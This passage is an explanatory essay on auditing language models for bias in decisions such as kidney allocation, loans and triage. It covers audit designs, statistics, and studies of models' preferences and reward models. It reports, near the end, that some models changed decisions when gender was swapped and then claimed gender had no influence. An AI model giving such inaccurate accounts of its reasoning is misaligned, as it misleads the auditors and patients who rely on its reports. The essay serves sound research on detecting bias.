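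Delphi's makers accept this, and cite the philosopher John Rawls in support. In 1951 Rawls proposed looking for moral principles in the patterns of people's judgments about cases. By 1971 he held that ethics must "work from both ends", with principles of justice and judgments correcting each other. Unlike Harsanyi and Goodin, Delphi's makers counted everything first and corrected the result afterwards. They did at least audit it against a public standard that they had not written, the Universal Declaration.

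Researchers still disagree about whether a machine should issue moral verdicts at all. Talat and colleagues would prefer machine ethics research to focus on current and near-future uses of AI, where people can hold someone accountable. Delphi's makers answer that AI systems already make decisions with moral consequences, and that regulation and human supervision can't keep up with all of them.

### After Delphi

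Other researchers have built Delphi into larger systems, for example to steer characters in text-based games away from harmful actions and to make chatbots safer. Users of these systems never see Delphi's verdicts, so prejudiced verdicts are harder to notice than they were on the public website.

Some of the original team have moved away from single verdicts. Taylor Sorensen, one of Delphi's authors, led *Value Kaleidoscope* (2024), in which a model lists the values, rights and duties relevant to a situation, including ones that conflict. This is part of pluralistic alignment, research that tries to represent many groups' values instead of their average. This approach addresses the complaint that Delphi presented one crowd's morality as everyone's, but a model that represents more people's values can also represent more of their prejudices.

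## Auditing language models that choose between people

Delphi's developers tested only whether it denied anyone's rights. To measure how much weight a model gives to a feature, an auditor has to vary that feature across decisions the model makes about people.

### Matched pairs and random profiles

In a matched-pair audit, an auditor might give the model a loan application from a 45-year-old black man and, in a separate conversation, the same application from a 45-year-old white man. The auditor counts how often the decision changes and in which direction.

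In an audit with randomized profiles, the auditor varies all the features independently, as the Moral Machine's website did, and fits a weight to each. Every answer carries information about several features, and the weights show how the features trade off, for example how many years of age count as much as heavy drinking. But the auditor must choose a form for the fitted model, and a plain weighted sum will miss a rule such as counting drinking only against young patients.

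Chance affects both designs, because language models usually pick each word at random from the likely ones. Suppose a model approves an application 90% of the time, whatever the applicant's race. Two runs will still disagree 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time, so an auditor who changed the race between them would report that 18% of decisions flipped, even though race had no effect. Running each unchanged case twice shows how much flipping to expect from chance alone. If the developer makes the model's word probabilities available, the auditor can read the probability of a yes directly instead of sampling.

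### How many trials an effect requires

Standard statistical formulas give a rough answer. If each version of the profile appears in its own set of cases, the auditor needs about

n ≈ 16p(1 − p) / d²

answers per version, where p is the usual approval rate and d is the difference to detect. This gives an 80% chance of finding the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With matched pairs, the number of pairs is about

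n ≈ 8f / d²

where f is the share of pairs in which the decision changes. For an approval rate of 50%, the numbers are:

| Difference to detect | Separate cases, per version | Matched pairs, all changes in one direction | Matched pairs, 20% change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 400 | 80 | 160 |
| 5 points | 1,600 | 160 | 640 |
| 1 point | 40,000 | 800 | 16,000 |

Matching helps because it removes the differences between cases. It helps less when the model is noisy, since random flips in both directions hide the net effect.

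The counts in these formulas are of independent cases, and repeated runs of one case don't add to them. If the effect of race varies across scenarios with a standard deviation of 10 points, an auditor with 14 scenarios can estimate the average effect only to within about 5 points, even with a million runs of each scenario.

An auditor who tests many features also needs a stricter significance level. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, a model that ignores all 20 features still has a 64% chance of failing at least one. *When the Top Answer Decides* (2026), an audit of six models for gender bias, corrects for this. In one test, which involved guessing a child's sex from a piece of writing, five of the six models leaned the same way, but only one model's lean remained significant after the correction.

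### An early audit of 70 decisions

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) audited Claude 2.0, which Anthropic has long since replaced. They had a language model write yes-or-no questions about people on 96 topics, such as whether to grant a visa or approve a loan or an organ transplant, and kept 70 of the topics. A yes was always good for the person. They filled in each question with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races, which made 9 × 3 × 5 × 70 = 9,450 prompts.

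For each prompt, they recorded the model's probability of answering yes and converted it to log odds. They then fitted a regression in which a feature's effect could vary between questions. A feature's discrimination score is its weight relative to a baseline of a 60-year-old white man. The score is in log odds, like the feature weights in a Bradley-Terry model, so a score of 1.0 would raise a 50% chance of a yes to 73%.

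Claude 2.0 favored women, non-binary people and people who were not white, and disfavored people over 60. Race had a smaller effect when a name implied it than when the prompt stated it. Rewriting the questions as bullet points, in emotional language or with typing errors changed the size of the effects but not their direction.

Adding an instruction to the prompt removed most of the effect. One version said that a technical quirk had forced the user to include the full profile and that the law forbade considering protected characteristics. The average score fell to about 0.15, and the new decisions correlated at about 0.92 with the old ones. A score of 0.15 still turns a 50% chance into about 54%, enough to decide close cases if a bank ranked applicants by the model's probabilities.

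The score for age also averages over decisions as different as organ transplants and mortgages, so an auditor enforcing a rule needs separate results for each decision.

### Kidney choices from the human studies

In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2026), Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues gave language models the same choices that people had faced in earlier kidney studies. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, all of which newer models have since surpassed.

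The first experiment used 14 scenarios. The two patients could differ in age (18 to 90), drinks per day before diagnosis (none to two) and number of dependents (none to two). In nine scenarios they differed in only one of these. Each model answered all 14 in order, 60 times, with its earlier answers still in its context.

The models usually chose the younger patient and the lighter drinker, as most people did, but they differed from people on dependents. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to choose the patient with fewer dependents. GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models chose the patient with more dependents when nothing else differed, but disagreed with the human majority when age or drinking also differed.

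The models' answers also varied far less than people's. Dickerson and colleagues counted how often each model gave the less common of its two answers to a scenario. The rate ranged from 0.2% for Llama 3.3 70B (2 of 840 answers) to 6.2% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Among people, 17.3% of answers went against the majority. Offering the models a coin flip made little difference, and they rarely chose it.

Getting the same answer every time limits what an auditor can learn from repeating a comparison. If a model picks the lighter drinker in 60 runs out of 60, the best-fitting weight on drinking is infinite, so the auditor knows the direction of the preference but not what would outweigh it. To find that out, the auditor has to test pairs in which other features favor the heavier drinker.

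Dickerson and colleagues tested language models on the eight patients and 28 pairs from the human kidney survey, running each model 30 times. All the models' rankings had the same top two and bottom two patients as people's. For the patients in between, people put age ahead of drinking, while many models did the reverse. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B always chose the lighter drinker, and the two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, regardless of the patients' other traits. People made exceptions, for instance when the younger patient drank heavily and had had cancer.

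Even these strict priorities depended on the set-up. When each question came in a fresh conversation, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku switched from putting drinking first to putting age first. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro chose whoever was labeled Patient A when the choice was between a young heavy drinker and an old light drinker in equal health. An auditor who had always labeled the younger patient as Patient A would have recorded a strong preference for youth. Asking each question in a fresh conversation changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's preferred patient in five of the 14 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro's in none.

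### Training models to agree with people

Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on the choices of 132 people, who had each judged 40 pairs of patients. The models trained on 30 of each person's choices, 3,960 in all, and had to predict the other 10. In a second version, people could also choose a coin flip.

| Model | Two options, before | Two options, after | With coin flip, before | With coin flip, after |
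|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 54.3% | 69.3% | 40.9% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.9% | 73.6% | 45.9% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3 14B | 58.0% | 76.7% | 45.2% | 65.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.1% | 72.1% | 41.4% | 56.4% |
| Decision tree | – | 77.6% | – | 64.4% |

The models also began to flip coins, but more than 60% of their flips came in cases where the person had made a choice. They did not flip in more than 75% of the cases where the person had.

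This experiment scores models by their agreement with people. Before training, the models chose the lighter drinker less often than people did. Afterwards they did so about as often, so part of the improvement in their score came from giving more weight to drinking. Any model that initially gave age less weight than people do would likewise improve its score partly by giving age more weight.

If a hospital has excluded drinking from its decisions, a higher agreement score can indicate a worse model. Suppose 70% of people choose the lighter drinker when two patients are otherwise alike. A model that obeys the exclusion by picking at random will agree with people half the time. A model that breaks it by always picking the lighter drinker will agree 70% of the time, so an agreement test will rank that model higher.

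The decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about age, drinks and dependents, predicted people's choices about as well as the best language model. A designer can see where a tree uses drinking and refit it without that column. Someone who fine-tunes a language model loses that option and gains little or no accuracy, at least when the cases are this simple.

### Exchange rates between nationalities

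Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to calculate how many lives from one country a model would trade for one from another. They described two outcomes, asked which the model preferred, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They swapped the order of the options to cancel any preference for the first, and fitted utilities with a version of the Thurstone-Mosteller model used on the Moral Machine data. For each nationality, they then fitted a curve

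U(N) = a ln N + b

where N is the number of lives. The exchange rate is the ratio of numbers at which two nationalities have equal utility. GPT-4o came out willing to trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also ranked lives in China above those in the United States, and lives in Pakistan above those in China.

A model can have an exchange rate of ten to one with only a mild preference for Japanese people. Suppose a is 0.1 for both countries, b is 0.23 higher for Japan, and the random part of the comparison has a variance of 1. The exchange rate is e^(0.23/0.1) ≈ 10, but the model chooses one Japanese life over one American life only 59% of the time. It also chooses to save ten people over one of the same nationality only 59% of the time. A mild preference produces an extreme exchange rate when the number of people saved hardly affects the model's choices, so an auditor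 should also report how often the model chooses each group when the numbers are equal.

Other critics doubt that the preference exists. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, repeated the comparison of countries with GPT-4o. The model ranked the nationalities when it used a four-point rating scale with no midpoint. On a five-point scale that included "no preference", it chose that answer for every pair of countries, so all 11 scored the same. *When the Top Answer Decides* describes a similar pattern with gender. Two of six models answered "girl" more than 80% of the time when forced to say who had written a child's phrase that gave no clue, but most of the six chose "can't tell" when that was an option.

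Bigman and Gray had made the same point about people and self-driving cars. The forced answers are still informative, because some decisions do force a choice. A hospital with one kidney and two patients can't act on "no preference" unless it has a lottery. Without one, whatever breaks the tie determines who gets the kidney. An auditor should therefore offer a neutral answer if and only if the finished system will have one.

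More recent work suggests that the utilities are consistent when the questions are all asked in one way, but change when they are asked in different ways. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), utilities fitted to seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, predicted 94% of the choices not used in the fitting, and 93% of those about countries. The paper also reports a gap between such utilities and what models do.

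*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested how models' choices between outcomes vary with the task they are doing. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared 50 outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. Each model judged every pair 20 times per setting, ten times in each order, for a total of 122,500 choices per model. The rankings stayed broadly the same, with an average correlation of 0.96 between tasks. But for the typical pair of outcomes, the largest exchange rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the smallest, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it was 3.68 times. The exchange rate between money and a human life nearly doubled from one task to another.

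In a separate test of preferences between countries, Trhlik and colleagues found that rewording the question had much less effect than changing the task. They also argue that a bare question is not a neutral baseline, since all five models favored rich Western countries more when asked bare questions than they did on average across the settings. A weight that an auditor measures with bare questions may therefore not hold when a hospital uses the same model to draft referral letters.

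### Identity statements and reward models

An auditor can also look for prejudice one step earlier, in the reward model. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (Kumar, He and colleagues, 2025) compares two copies of the same response, each with a different statement in front of it, such as "I am a woman" and "I am a man". A reward model that ignores such statements should prefer each copy half the time.

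The main example was a model trained on legal advice from Reddit, using upvotes as a proxy for preferences. It preferred the woman's copy to the man's about 90% of the time, and the black person's copy to the white person's about 79% of the time. The statements could also outweigh the quality of the answers. The model normally picked the better of two answers 79% of the time, but its accuracy fell by 18 percentage points when the worse answer began with "I am a woman" and the better one had no statement.

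These preferences seem to come from the training data. The underlying language models had different preferences before training, but after training on Reddit data, they all favored women and black people. Reward models that Kumar and colleagues trained on a different dataset, with machine-written responses, tended to prefer white speakers to black speakers, and speakers who didn't state their race to both. The reward model that Demir and colleagues tested also tended to favor white users, though in that test the prompt stated the user's identity.

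An identity statement inside a response, such as "I am a woman", can distort training by raising that response's score above those of competing responses. But Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that few real responses open this way, so their test shows that a reward model is sensitive to identity, but not how often this would affect training.

To fix this, they added three copies of each training example, with randomly chosen statements in front of the two responses. They assumed that the statements would not have changed people's preferences. Because the statements are assigned at random, they no longer help predict which response people preferred, so giving them weight does not improve the fit. This greatly reduced the loss of accuracy on altered responses and barely lowered accuracy on ordinary ones. Training with statements about gender also partly protected against statements about race.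 The method is a form of constraint-based exclusion.

### Newer audits of age, race and lifestyle

*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reviews several recent audits of language models in triage, the sorting of emergency patients by urgency. One audit compared the models' decisions with what later happened to patients. It found that models changed priorities in harmful ways in response to a patient's age, substance use, homelessness or psychiatric history, but not in response to race, language or insurance. Testing only for racial bias would therefore have missed these harms.

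In another audit in the same review, between 9.9% and 43.8% of decisions changed when the patient's gender was swapped, depending on the model. Without the comparison with unchanged cases described above, we cannot tell how many of those changes were due to gender.

Race still affects models' decisions in other settings. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) reports the rate at which each model decided in favor of a group in a set of moral dilemmas, minus the rate at which it decided against that group. For Hispanic people, the result was −15.8 points for DeepSeek-V3.2, −4.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and −3.3 for Gemini 3 Flash. Only DeepSeek's figure clearly exceeds the margin of error.

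Testing whether a model uses a feature requires varying the feature, because the model's own account can be wrong. The models in *Do Gender Cues Affect LLM Value Trade-offs?* (2026) often changed their decision when the man and the woman in a dilemma swapped roles, then reported that gender had not influenced it.

Removing a forbidden feature from the prompt isn't enough to prevent bias. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) cites an experiment in which proxies in medical notes triggered biased triage even after researchers had removed explicit identifiers. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) tests ten models on children's cases, changing race as well as social and economic details while keeping the symptoms the same.

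### What it takes to fail a model

After measuring how much weight a model gives a feature, an auditor still needs a standard for judging whether that weight is wrong. In an example from *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* (2026), a model was asked to divide its preference for a kidney recipient among patients aged 50, 80 and 90. It put 80% on the youngest and cited life expectancy. American kidney policy uses age for much the same reason, while a rule like Germany's for self-driving cars would forbid using age. Tamkin and colleagues treat a discrimination score of zero as the ideal, but leave others to decide when a model that favors historically disadvantaged groups needs correcting. A usable standard has to specify which feature is forbidden in which decision, and whether the ban covers proxies and favorable treatment.

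An audit also needs a limit on how large an effect is acceptable, because no finite number of trials can prove that a weight is zero. The common practice of passing a model when the difference is not statistically significant makes small audits easier to pass. With 200 answers per version and an approval rate of 50%, a measured difference of zero is compatible with a true gap of almost 10 percentage points. A better rule is to pass the model only if the whole margin of error lies within the limit, which puts the burden of proof on the model's supplier. For a limit of 2 points, that takes about 4,800 answers per version, even if the measured difference is zero. Matched pairs would reduce the number. Even a 2-point limit may be too generous for a system that ranks people to decide who gets a kidney.

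Finally, someone must have a duty to act on the result, because researchers who publish a failure can't withdraw the model. The federal rule on clinical algorithms gives American health care providers such a duty, but it doesn't specify how large an effect requires them to stop using a tool. Providers may also struggle to find out which model an auditor tested. Most audits reach commercial models through an online service with no fixed version, as *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* points out, so the developer may have changed the model before anyone reads the results.

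Some organizations have a second model or a person review the first model's decisions as part of the system. *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (2026) warns that this review can create a false sense of safety if the reviewer isn't independent or has too little capacity. If a reviewer can check only one in ten decisions, chosen at random, about nine-tenths of the biased ones will go unreviewed.
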